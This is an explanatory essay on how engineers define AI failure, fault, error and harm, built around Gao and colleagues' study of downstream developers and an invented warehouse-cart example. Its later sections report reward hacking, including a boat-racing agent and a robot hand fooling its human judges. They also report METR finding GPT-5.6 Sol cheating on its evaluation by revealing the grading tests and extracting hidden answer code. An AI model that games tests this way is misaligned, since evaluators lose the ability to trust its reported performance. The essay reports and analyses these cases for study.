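# Defining AI failure: component behaviour, immediate harm, and what the definition leaves out

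## What do engineers mean by fault, error, failure and harm?

An AI failure is an event in which part of a computer system that learned its behaviour from data behaves wrongly, usually causing harm. The term has no settled meaning. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) apply it both to a fatal crash of an Uber car driving semi-autonomously and to a PayPal virtual assistant that replied "Great!" to someone who had written "I got scammed".

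Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) give a narrower definition from software engineering in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, a study of how programmers deal with AI failures in practice. They define an AI failure as any case in which an AI component produces "unintended, incorrect, or unsafe behaviour" that results in immediate technical harm. The cause may be an accidental mistake, an unpredictable interaction with the environment or a deliberate attack. The definition uses words that are technical terms in older branches of engineering, and different groups of engineers use them in conflicting ways.

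An AI component is the learned part of a larger program. Gao and colleagues describe AI-based software as a mix of hand-coded algorithms and learned components. Training produces the learned components by adjusting a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. Many teams now skip most of that work. They take a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained on a large dataset for general tasks, from a platform such as Hugging Face and adapt it to their own application, often by training it a little further on their own data (fine-tuning). People who build software this way are called downstream developers, and they may not get basic information about the model they download.

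### From fault to failure

The standard reference for the older vocabulary is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which builds on work that a joint committee on fault-tolerant computing began in 1980. It defines its terms for computing systems of any size, from a single logic gate to a network with its human operators.

Engineers begin by defining a system as anything that interacts with other things across a boundary. A system consists of components, each of which is a smaller system. The system's function is what people intend it to do, and the functional specification describes that function. The system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user can be another machine.

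A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers stops being correct, meaning it no longer implements the system's function. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". A fault can cause an error, and an error can cause a failure, but neither step is certain. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. An error may not cause a failure if a backup compensates for it, or if the program overwrites the bad value before anything reads it.

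Users can observe a failure, at least in principle, but investigators infer the fault behind it afterwards. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter because two investigators may stop at different points as they trace the causes back.

Fault is a wide category. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight criteria, such as whether a fault arises in development or in use, and whether somebody caused it maliciously. Eight two-way choices would give 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Decaying hardware, programming mistakes, bad management decisions and computer viruses all count as faults. An attack is a malicious external fault. To succeed, it usually needs a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one do damage. Attacks and accidents therefore both enter the chain as faults and go through the same steps from there. This is a precedent for Gao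 and colleagues, who put mistakes and deliberate exploitation under one heading.

The chain also repeats from one level of a system to the next. If component A passes a wrong value to component B, this is a failure at A's boundary, because A has delivered incorrect service. For B, the same event is an external fault, and B goes on computing with the bad value. In the words of the paper, a component's failure "causes a permanent or transient fault in the system that contains the component". The same event can therefore be correctly called a failure or a fault, depending on where the speaker draws the boundary. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated driving that draws on the car-safety standard ISO 26262, similarly notes that a subsystem in an error state can result in a fault for the whole system.

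### A pallet in the aisle

In an invented example, a small firm builds a driverless cart to carry boxes around a warehouse. It downloads a pre-trained image model and fine-tunes it on 20,000 of its own photographs to classify each camera frame as "floor" or "obstacle". A tired annotator has labelled 300 pictures of low, empty pallets as floor.

Training on those labels leaves a fault in the model's weights. The fault stays dormant as long as the aisles are clear. When somebody leaves an empty pallet in the cart's way, the camera frame activates the fault, and the model scores "floor" higher than "obstacle". That internal state is an error, but nothing outside the model has changed yet. The AI component fails when the model outputs "floor" to the route planner.

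For the cart, that report is a fault. The planner has no bug, but it plots a path straight through the pallet, and that path is an error in the cart's state. The cart fails when it hits the pallet. A box then slides off and breaks a worker's toe, which is the harm.

A laser scanner in the bumper could have stopped the cart short of the pallet. The model would still have output "floor", so the component would still have failed, but the failure would not have led to a collision. Avižienis and colleagues call such a safeguard protective redundancy.

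The start of the chain is less definite than its end. The annotator mislabelled the pictures, but the firm's labelling instructions may never have mentioned pallets, in which case an investigator might well place the fault in the instructions. Or the bad labels may have been in the data behind the pre-trained model, so that the firm acquired the fault with the model. Avižienis and colleagues warned in 2004 that off-the-shelf components may contain unknown faults and that their specifications may be incomplete or even incorrect. They were writing about conventional hardware and software, but the warning fits a downloaded model at least as well.

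### The same words in a different order

Other engineers would switch the labels "error" and "fault" in the pallet story. The joint vocabulary for systems and software engineering published by the standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE, numbered 24765, first defines error as a "human action that produces an incorrect result" (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017). It first defines fault, for which "bug" is a synonym, as the "manifestation of an error in software". In this usage, the annotator's slip is the error, the flawed weights are the fault, and the chain runs from error to fault to failure.

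The same two entries also contain the opposite order. Further down, they define an error as an "erroneous state of the system" and a fault as a defect that could result in an error once something activates it. These definitions come from a separate standard on systems assurance and agree with those of Avižienis and colleagues. When a document cites 24765 for the word "error", the word may therefore refer to either a person's slip or a machine's state. Khlaaf (2023) adopts the 24765 definitions for AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, keeps both senses of error in a single line, and warns that these terms lack consistent meanings across standards and domains.

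In reliability engineering, which developed around parts that wear out, a fault can come after the failure. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, treat a failure as an event at one point in time and a fault as the lasting state in which an item cannot perform its required function. A light bulb fails when the filament breaks, and the fault lasts until somebody changes the bulb.

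Of the three words, failure has the most consistent definitions, though they still differ on important points. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, a system fails when it loses the ability to do something it is required to do, or when it can't do so within limits that somebody set in advance. The first half fits the light bulb but not the cart's model, which could never recognise a low pallet and so has lost no ability. Only the second half covers a component that was inadequate from the day it went into service, and it applies only if someone specified the limits.

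The safety engineer Nancy Leveson offered a third definition in 1995, which Scott and Yampolskiy apply to AI. She defined a failure as the inability of a system or component to perform its expected function, or its nonperformance of that function, for a specified time and under specified environmental conditions. If the firm specified its cart for well-lit aisles and the collision happened in a dark one, the missed pallet arguably falls outside the definition, however serious the injury to the worker's toe. Like Avižienis and colleagues, Scott and Yampolskiy also distinguish a failure, which is an event, from an error, which is a state that may lead to one.

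### Hazard, accident and harm

The terms so far describe how a machine departs from what people want of it, but safety engineers use other terms for what happens to people and things. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm to health, life, assets or the environment. A cart moving towards a pallet that it has mistaken for floor is in a hazardous condition before a bystander would notice anything wrong. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, gives the comparable example of a "slow down" road sign misclassified in fog.

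Risk is a measure of how likely a hazard is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Habli expresses it as the product of the two. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is a language model that produces text biased against some groups. She rates the severity as critical and the likelihood as between one in a thousand and one in ten.

An accident is the event in which the loss occurs. Scott and Yampolskiy quote Leveson's 1995 definition, in which an accident is undesired and unplanned, though "not necessarily unexpected", and causes at least a specified level of loss. Car crashes, for example, are unplanned even though everyone expects some to happen. "Incident" is a looser term for an event that links a system to harm, and definitions differ on whether near misses count.

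Harm is the loss itself. According to Gao and colleagues, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 concerns physical injury and damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Habli describes a similar tradition, which centres on physical health and has more recently added psychological well-being. He observes that discussions of AI safety use the word much more broadly, to include discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations and threats to democratic institutions.

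Hazards and failures overlap but are not the same. Leveson (2003) points out in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that components can fail without an accident, and that accidents can happen when every component works as specified.

The table applies three of the vocabularies to the pallet story. For ISO/IEC/IEEE, it uses the human-first order, except for the model's internal state, where only the other senses of "error" apply.

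| Event | Avižienis and colleagues | ISO/IEC/IEEE | Leveson's 1995 definitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator labels pallets as floor | Human-made fault | Error (human action) | No failure yet |
| Weights carry the bad labels | Dormant fault | Fault | No failure yet |
| "Floor" outscores "obstacle" inside the model | Error | Error (wrong value or state) | No failure yet |
| Model reports "floor" to the planner | **Failure** of the component, fault in the cart | **Failure** of the component, if its specification covers pallets | **Failure** of the component, if conditions were as specified |
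| Cart hits the pallet | **Failure** of the cart | **Failure** of the cart | **Failure** of the cart, on the same proviso |
| Box breaks a worker's toe | Consequence, which sets the severity of the failure | Outside the definition | Accident, if the loss reaches the specified level |

In all three columns, "failure" first applies when the model passes its wrong answer to the planner, whether or not anyone is hurt. Avižienis and colleagues use harm to grade failures, from minor ones, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic ones, where it is orders of magnitude larger. Gao and colleagues include harm in the definition itself. Read literally, their "AI failure" requires both the model's wrong report and damage resulting from it, so if the laser scanner stops the cart in time, no AI failure has occurred.

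### What was the model required to do?

Every definition of failure above compares behaviour with a standard, whether a function, a specification or an expectation. For a whole vehicle, engineers can often write that standard down. Khlaaf gives a sample safety requirement that a test driver with the right instruments can check: a self-driving car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

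The warehouse firm has nothing like this for its model. Nobody wrote a rule for what a pallet looks like from twenty centimetres above the ground. The firm supplied 20,000 labelled photographs from which the model learned a rule in training, and those labels are the nearest thing to a written requirement. But the annotator labelled low pallets as floor, so the model's report was correct according to the labels, and might well have been scored as correct on a test set from the same annotator. Habli calls the general problem under-specificity, a gap between the human intentions behind an AI system and the concrete specifications that its developers work from.

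Avižienis and colleagues allow for bad specifications by judging failure against the function that people intended. A service can therefore match its written description and still fail, which reveals a fault in the specification. Under this approach, failures become, in their words, "subjective and disputable", and people may recognise one only by its consequences. This matters little in the warehouse, where everyone agrees that a cart should not drive into pallets, but agreement is harder to find elsewhere. Scott and Yampolskiy list as an AI failure the Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre on social media, while granting that it has exactly its intended effect. They call it a failure because many Western observers would consider the consequences harmful. It is hard to see how the software meets the definition of failure that they quote from Leveson, unless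 the expected function is the one those observers would have chosen. When a component has learned its behaviour and nobody has written that behaviour down, it is unclear whose expectations determine what it was required to do.

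## Where does this definition of AI failure come from?

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied what worries downstream developers. The original version of their paper, *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, did not define an AI failure. They added the definition in a later version, renamed *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, after they had finished the interviews, the survey and the review of past incidents.

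The definition comes from a software engineering study by Haoyu Gao, Mansooreh Zahedi and Hong Yi Lin of the University of Melbourne, James Davis of Purdue University, Christoph Treude of Singapore Management University, and Wenxin Jiang, who was at Purdue for most of the project. They saw that researchers had published many lists of AI risks and ways to reduce them, and governments had written guidance, but nobody had studied how the developers who put pre-trained models into products deal with those risks. So they asked which safety problems concern these developers, what they do about them, and what gets in the way.

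### Four phrases to test

Gao and colleagues define an AI failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour by an AI component that results in immediate technical harm.

To apply the term "the AI component", somebody has to decide where the learned part of a system ends. This is easy for the warehouse cart, which has one image model and an ordinary route planner. It is harder for some of the software that the interviewees build. One interviewee screens his language model's output with Llama Guard, a second model that checks for harmful content. If an offensive reply gets past Llama Guard, either model could be the component that failed, or both. Other interviewees adjust a model's behaviour by rewording its prompt, the written instructions that accompany each request, which are neither learned nor quite ordinary code.

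Behaviour need only fit one of the adjectives "unintended, incorrect, or unsafe", and each requires a different standard. Behaviour is judged unintended against what somebody intended, incorrect against a right answer, and unsafe against a limit on acceptable risk. The interviewees did not always have these standards. One said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". Another said that people disagree about whether an annotation is correct, and that settling the matter can take months.

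The definition's range of causes groups accidents, surprises and attacks together, although a team would probably prevent each in a different way. The definition also requires "immediate technical harm" but gives no measure of how soon or how directly the harm must follow. Gao and colleagues give carbon emissions and superintelligence as examples of what it excludes. Both are so remote that they are little help with nearer cases, such as a company dismissing an employee because of a model's output.

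### From "AI safety" to "AI failures"

Gao and colleagues posted the study on 25 March 2025, replaced it the next day and revised it on 17 July, each time under the "AI safety" title. The "AI failures" version cites a 2026 standard from Underwriters Laboratories, a safety certification company, so it must date from that year or later.

In the July text, Gao and colleagues say they internally used a definition of AI safety by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. That definition covers accidental risks, from unpredictable system behaviour to negligent use, and deliberate ones, such as malicious use and adversarial attacks, in which somebody crafts an input to fool a model. The causes in the later definition of AI failure almost certainly come from this one. However, negligent use has no obvious place in a definition that concerns what a component does.

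The requirement of immediate harm does not come from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. In March 2025, Gao and colleagues observed that some definitions of AI safety cover only direct harm, while others also cover broader concerns about how people use AI. They imposed none of these definitions on their interviewees, to avoid biasing the answers. In the later version, they adopt a definition close to the direct-harm end of this range.

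They justify this by what they heard in interviews. They write that their questions used "AI safety" because it was the prevailing term, but that participants "organically focused the discussion on concrete engineering failures". The data centred on immediate technical harms, so indirect harms and existential risks fell outside the study. The later version keeps the phrase "AI safety" mainly as the name of a larger goal to which preventing failures contributes.

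Much of the section on what developers do is the March text with new labels. "Performance safety tradeoffs" became "performance failure mitigation tradeoffs", and output filters, which the March text described as a safeguard against safety violations, became a safeguard against AI failures. The survey numbers did not change, so the new wording describes old answers. In both versions, respondents score 3.22 for how often they test a model when the concern is its behaviour, and 2.95 when the concern is data.

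There are reasons beyond these interviews to avoid the word "safety". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli borrow the idea of concept creep from psychology, where it describes how a word for harm gradually spreads to milder cases and to new kinds of cases. They argue that "safety", as people apply it to AI, has spread in both directions from its meaning in safety science. Gao and colleagues replaced it with "failure", which sounds narrower, but they kept the same broad groups of concerns, including misuse as well as model behaviour.

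### What the developers said

Gao and colleagues report 18 interviews in the March version and analyse 16 in the July and later versions. They found most of the interviewees through Hugging Face, starting with the largest organisations and working down, and five through their own professional contacts. Each interview lasted about an hour and followed the stages of software development, from choosing a model to maintaining the finished product. The interviewers asked about concerns first and then practices. More interviewees worked with language models than with image models.

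The interviewers asked about "AI safety" and let people say what it meant to them. If an answer went far beyond the borrowed definition, the interviewers steered the conversation back. The July text gives two examples of such answers, carbon emissions and a superintelligence that replaces humans. The later version places both topics outside the study's scope.

The interviewers' steering weakens the claim that participants focused on immediate technical harms on their own. If several participants had wanted to talk about long-range harms, an interviewer would have moved them on, and the transcripts would still be mostly about engineering. The claim may still be true, because the interviewers stepped in only when they thought it necessary, and most conversations may never have needed it. But the interviews are poor evidence that developers regard indirect harm as a separate subject.

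Gao and colleagues identified eight concerns in the transcripts and sorted them into three groups. The data group covers what the datasets behind a model contain and how a team stores and transfers its data. The model behaviour group covers harmful or biased output, leaks of private information, and unreliability, which includes confident but false statements from language models. The misuse and exploitation group covers people who use the software irresponsibly or outside its purpose, and people who attack it or use it to do harm. Five further interviews produced no new concerns, which Gao and colleagues took as a sign that they had done enough interviews.

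They then surveyed 86 practitioners, using questions taken directly from the interviews and again giving no definition. At least 78% of respondents rated each of the eight concerns "very important" or "extremely important". Because the ratings were high for every concern, the survey can confirm that developers recognise these concerns but can't do much to rank them.

Developers' actions are less impressive than their concerns. In the March 2025 count, 14 interviewees described testing their models for safety, but some only tried a handful of questions and read the answers. Only five described looking into a model's background before using it, and three the data behind it. One interviewee said that many people seem to choose Meta's models, and that with those "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Of the practices in the survey, respondents reported collecting users'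 feedback on safety least often, and 12.8% never did it. The later definition makes harm a condition of failure, but developers who don't ask users what went wrong are unlikely to hear about harm outside the office.

Most respondents also agreed on why the work is hard: 87% said it is difficult to see how models reach their outputs, 85% said suitable tests and benchmarks are missing, and 79% said vague rules were a problem. One interviewee's team had to follow a policy against "untrusted" third-party libraries that never explained which libraries those were, so the team sometimes had to decide for itself. Another interviewee admitted to fixing the problems they could see, which leaves out the ones nobody expected.

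### What had gone wrong in practice

Gao and colleagues compared developers' worries with actual incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms from AI systems. They downloaded all 874 incidents on 13 January 2025, so the results don't cover anything later.

Two authors read each incident's description and labelled it with one or more of the eight concerns. They began with two rounds of 50 incidents, discussed their differences, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, which they call good. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. They then labelled the remaining incidents independently, 100 at a time, and settled disagreements as they arose.

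The table sets the three sources side by side. The interview column uses the March 2025 count, which included 18 people.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it | Survey importance score | Incidents | Share of 874 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability and robustness of the model | 8 | 4.27 | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 270 | 30.9% |
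| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 242 | 27.7% |
| Contents of fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 66 | 7.6% |
| Data management | 4 | 4.35 | 27 | 3.1% |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 18 | 2.1% |
| Contents of pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 4 | 0.5% |

Reliability problems are the most common, occurring in just over half of all incidents. A typical case is a self-driving car that runs a red light or mistakes one object for another. The percentages add up to far more than 100 because an incident can have more than one label. The annotators assigned 1,350 labels in all, about one and a half per incident. In 15.1% of incidents, the annotators found both an unreliable model and irresponsible or unintended use. Gao and colleagues read this as a sign that organisations often adopt unreliable software too early and for purposes it was not built for.

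The interviews match the incidents fairly well on model behaviour. Harmful output and unreliability were among the concerns that interviewees raised most, and they are also the two most frequent incident labels. The match is weaker on misuse. Only six interviewees mentioned irresponsible or unintended use, and it had the lowest score in the survey, yet it appears in nearly a third of incidents. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers pay it too little attention. The survey supports this conclusion only weakly, since the lowest score is just 0.35 below the highest.

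The gap is widest for data. The three concerns with the highest survey scores are the contents of fine-tuning data, leaks from the model and the contents of pre-training data, but together they account for only 88 of the 1,350 labels. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because the database records what users see, which is a better explanation than developers worrying about the wrong things. In the warehouse example, a worker could report that the cart drove into a pallet, but only somebody inside the firm could find the 300 mislabelled photographs. Without them, an annotator would label the incident only as a reliability problem.

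Avižienis and colleagues would call bad training data a fault and the model's wrong output a failure. The table therefore counts causes and their effects as if they were competing categories. Developers who worry about fine-tuning data may be worrying about the cause of many of the reliability incidents, at a stage when they can still do something about it.

The comparison has other limits, most of which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The interviewees may not have built any of the systems in the database, which has a higher proportion of safety-critical systems than their own work. The database also depends on what people choose to report. Gao and colleagues therefore do not directly link particular worries to particular incidents, and they warn that their findings may not apply to safety-critical software, where rules are usually stricter.

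### Does the definition fit the data?

The annotators decided which of eight concerns each incident involved. They did not have to judge whether an AI component had misbehaved and caused immediate technical harm, so the kappa of 0.71 measures agreement only about the concerns, not about whether an incident was an AI failure. Gao and colleagues do not report removing incidents that fell outside the definition, and their percentages suggest that they removed none, since 440 incidents make 50.3% only if the total is the full 874.

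Some of the 874 probably would not qualify. The database includes near-harms, in which no harm has yet occurred. The label for irresponsible or unintended use also covers cases in which people relied too heavily on software or used it for something it was not meant to do. Gao and colleagues mention employers who dismissed staff based solely on AI decisions, and people who used software without medical certification for medical purposes. In such cases the model may have been wrong, or it may have done what its developers built it to do.

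In the later version, the authors address this problem under construct validity, which is whether a study measures the concept it claims to measure. They answer that the interviews centred on immediate technical harms and that both the survey questions and the incident labels came from the interview themes, so all three sources measure the same thing.

The table depends on the shared labels to make its sources comparable, but sharing a label doesn't make every incident an AI failure. An interviewee's worry about irresponsible use counts as a concern even if no harm follows. When an annotator gives the same label to a real incident, it is still necessary to check separately that a component misbehaved and that the incident meets the harm condition. The interviews can't be used to check either condition, even if no interviewee mentioned carbon emissions.

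The effect on the results is hard to know, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. Of the 270 incidents labelled as irresponsible or unintended use, about 132 also have the reliability label, which leaves about 138 without it. Some of those 138 would still meet the definition, for example because the model produced biased output. If none of them did, and all other incidents stayed in, reliability problems would make up about 60% of the remaining 736 incidents instead of 50.3%. They would still be the most common kind, so the study's main finding about incidents would hold. The exact shares are less certain, because they describe the AI Incident Database in January 2025, and an unknown number of those incidents are not AI failures under the later definition.

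## When is a learned component's behaviour wrong?

To count an incident as an AI failure, one must first decide whether the component behaved wrongly. In Gao and colleagues' definition, "unintended" refers to the designers' purpose, "incorrect" to a specification or the facts, and "unsafe" to the risk of harm. These standards often agree, but the invented cases in the table show how behaviour can meet one and fail another.

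| Case | Unintended? | Incorrect? | Unsafe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A translation model turns a recipe into accurate but rhyming English | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot playing the murderer in a detective game gives a false alibi | No | Yes, as a statement of fact | No |
| A chatbot whose makers want it to answer any question about medicines tells a distressed user the lethal dose of a painkiller | No | No | Yes |
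| The warehouse cart's model reports a shadow as an obstacle, and the cart stops | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model reports a low pallet as floor while a worker is standing beside it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Incorrect" can mean untrue, or it can mean inconsistent with the script or training labels a component was given. The false alibi is untrue but follows the game's script exactly. Similarly, the cart's report of "floor" matches the training labels but not what is in the aisle.

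A developer who sees only a model's output can tell when it is incorrect, but needs to know about the rest of the system to tell whether it is unsafe. Mistaking a shadow for an obstacle causes a delay of a few seconds in a warehouse, but the same kind of mistake could kill somebody on a motorway, where a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit by a lorry behind it.

### Why nobody writes the full specification

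Teams often train a model because they can't write the rule themselves, as with the warehouse firm and its pallets. Even the parts of a task that people can describe are too numerous to list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. Its designer can penalise breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and penalising every possible disruption may not be feasible. The designer wants the robot to move the box within the limits of common sense, but the reward doesn't include those limits.

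Sometimes developers can state the goal exactly and still can't train on it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so developers usually reward the game score, which goes up when the agent kills monsters or collects gold. Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone in conversation, are too vague to state exactly. In both cases, developers train the model on a substitute for what they want.

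Testing can only partly show whether a learned component's behaviour is wrong. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), representative tests for general-purpose AI are hard to design, and some problems may appear only in real use.

### One wrong answer from an accurate model

Suppose the warehouse firm corrects the labels in its test set and requires the model to classify 98% of the 1,000 frames correctly. The model classifies 980 correctly and passes. The other 20 all show low pallets, which it classifies as floor. A week later, the cart drives into a low pallet.

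A required percentage applies to a whole set of answers, so no single answer can breach it. The model still meets its specification after the collision, although its report about the pallet was false. People who disagree about whether this is a failure may do so because some are judging the model and others are judging the answer.

Gao and colleagues define AI failures as instances of behaviour. Under their definition, a single false report that injures a worker is a failure however accurate the model is overall. This seems right for a definition of events, but whether the firm should withdraw the model depends on how often such events occur and how bad they are. The 98% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because the twenty errors suggest that the cart will hit almost every low pallet in its way. The same number of errors scattered at random might be tolerable.

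Researchers often report a system's accuracy but say little else about its failures. *Reporting Risks in AI-Based Assistive Technology Research* (Ahmadi, Lewis and Sukhai, 2024) reviewed a sample of 100 papers from 2017 to 2022 about AI-based technology for people with visual impairments. It counted 74% of them as considering possible failures, but reporting accuracy was enough to qualify. Only 22% gave an example of a failure, and 32% explained when or how the technology would fail. Only 2% discussed the consequences, so readers of nearly all the papers would not learn whether a wrong answer is a nuisance or could send somebody into traffic.

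### Dangerous without being broken

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), gives car engineers a separate vocabulary for systems that work as built but are still dangerous. The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics and assumes that the intended design is safe. That assumption can fail for a car that relies on sensors and complex algorithms to understand its surroundings, because the car may misread the road without having any fault that ISO 26262 covers. ISO notes that this is particularly relevant to machine learning.

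The central term in ISO 21448 is functional insufficiency, which can take two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or flaw in the requirements. For example, a specification might omit an uncommon road sign, so the car can't handle it properly. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either one contributes to hazardous behaviour when activated by a circumstance that ISO calls a triggering condition.

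In one of the standard's examples, a car's automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the performance insufficiency is the system's limited ability to tell signs from vehicles. Nothing has to break for this to happen, and the system may have had this limitation since it left the factory.

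The warehouse cart fits this scheme fairly well. If the firm's labelling instructions never mentioned pallets, they contain an insufficiency of specification. The low pallet in the aisle is the triggering condition. The model's output of "floor" is an output insufficiency, ISO's term for the result when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in one element of a vehicle. An output insufficiency can cause hazardous behaviour alone or in combination with others. In terms of faults, errors and failures, the same output is a component failure. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different countermeasures.

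ISO 21448 also allows for occasional wrong answers. Engineers set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and then a testable validation target. The target might be no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a set length, or one hazardous event of a given severity in a set number of parking manoeuvres. A car can therefore make a dangerous mistake during testing and still meet its target. This makes sense for deciding whether to sell the car, but it doesn't settle whether the mistake was a failure.

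The standard depends mostly on risk. A limit on performance counts as a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to the system's inability to deal with foreseeable misuse. Until engineers establish that link, they can call the limit only a "potential" functional insufficiency. The aim is to avoid unreasonable risk, which ISO defines as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers therefore need a moral judgement, as well as measurements, to decide whether a car brakes for road signs too often.

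In December 2024, ISO extended this approach to AI with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It addresses undesired safety-related behaviour of a vehicle caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in its AI elements. It therefore covers both limited performance and more conventional defects. The document concentrates on machine learning, and one clause deals with restricting the occurrence of output insufficiencies rather than eliminating them. Another clause classifies errors by their effect on safety, so a model's wrong answers need not all be treated as equally serious.

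### Meeting the specification and missing the purpose

A model can also cause harm by doing very well at what its designers specified. This is a central topic of a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poorly designed AI. The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may choose the wrong objective function, the quantity that training tries to maximise. The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check the model against it often, for instance because each check takes a person's time. Or the objective may be right but the training data poor, as with the cart and its mislabelled pallets.

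Amodei and colleagues point out that maximising a wrong objective would lead to harmful results even with perfect learning and unlimited data. One such result is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In their invented example, an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes instead of cleaning.

A real case from the same year involved CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They used the game score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught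 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

The boat's behaviour was excellent as measured by the score. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, write that a program like this is "simply doing what was specified, and incredibly well". The behaviour was also harmless, since nobody was on the boat. The only reason to call it wrong is that the researchers wanted the agent to race.

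Having people judge the results doesn't always solve the problem. In another case that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added visual cues to help the judges estimate depth.

These are old experiments with fairly simple programs, but newer models do the same kind of thing. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR sets models programming tasks and estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model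 more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

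The estimate of the model's ability depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, although all of them come from the same model and the same tasks. METR had to decide what counts as success, because it could not determine this from the marking software or the model's output.

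This cheating is wrong for different reasons in different cases. If a task forbids a strategy and the model uses it, the behaviour is incorrect because it violates a written specification. If the model exploits a bug that nobody thought to mention, the testers can only appeal to what they meant. METR adds that the exact wording of instructions can influence how often models cheat, so a more complete specification might change both the model's behaviour and whether that behaviour counts as incorrect. Gao and colleagues would not count the cheating METR describes as an AI failure unless it led to immediate harm, even if it was clearly unintended.

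### Systems that never worked

In all of these examples, the model could at least do something useful. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that many AI products don't work, and that discussions of AI ethics and policy too often assume they do. From a database of more than 800 cases, they selected 283 in which the reported harm was caused by the failure of a technology described as AI, machine learning or data-driven.

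They catalogued the ways products fail because they had tried to define functionality and found three definitions unsatisfactory. Fitness for the intended use is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Living up to the vendor's claims is incomplete because the vendor's specification may not solve the problem. Meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the product is too broad because it brings in wider ethical concerns.

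| Type of failure | Varieties | One of the cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually or practically impossible | Software to infer "criminality" from a person's appearance |
| Engineering failures | Bad design, bad implementation, missing safety features | An Idaho formula for disability assistance, whose developers had discarded two-thirds of their records because of errors |
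| Failures after deployment | Poor robustness, attacks, unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police used unsuitable images in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | False, overstated or misrepresented capabilities | ScaleFactor, a company that sold AI accounting which human accountants mostly did by hand |

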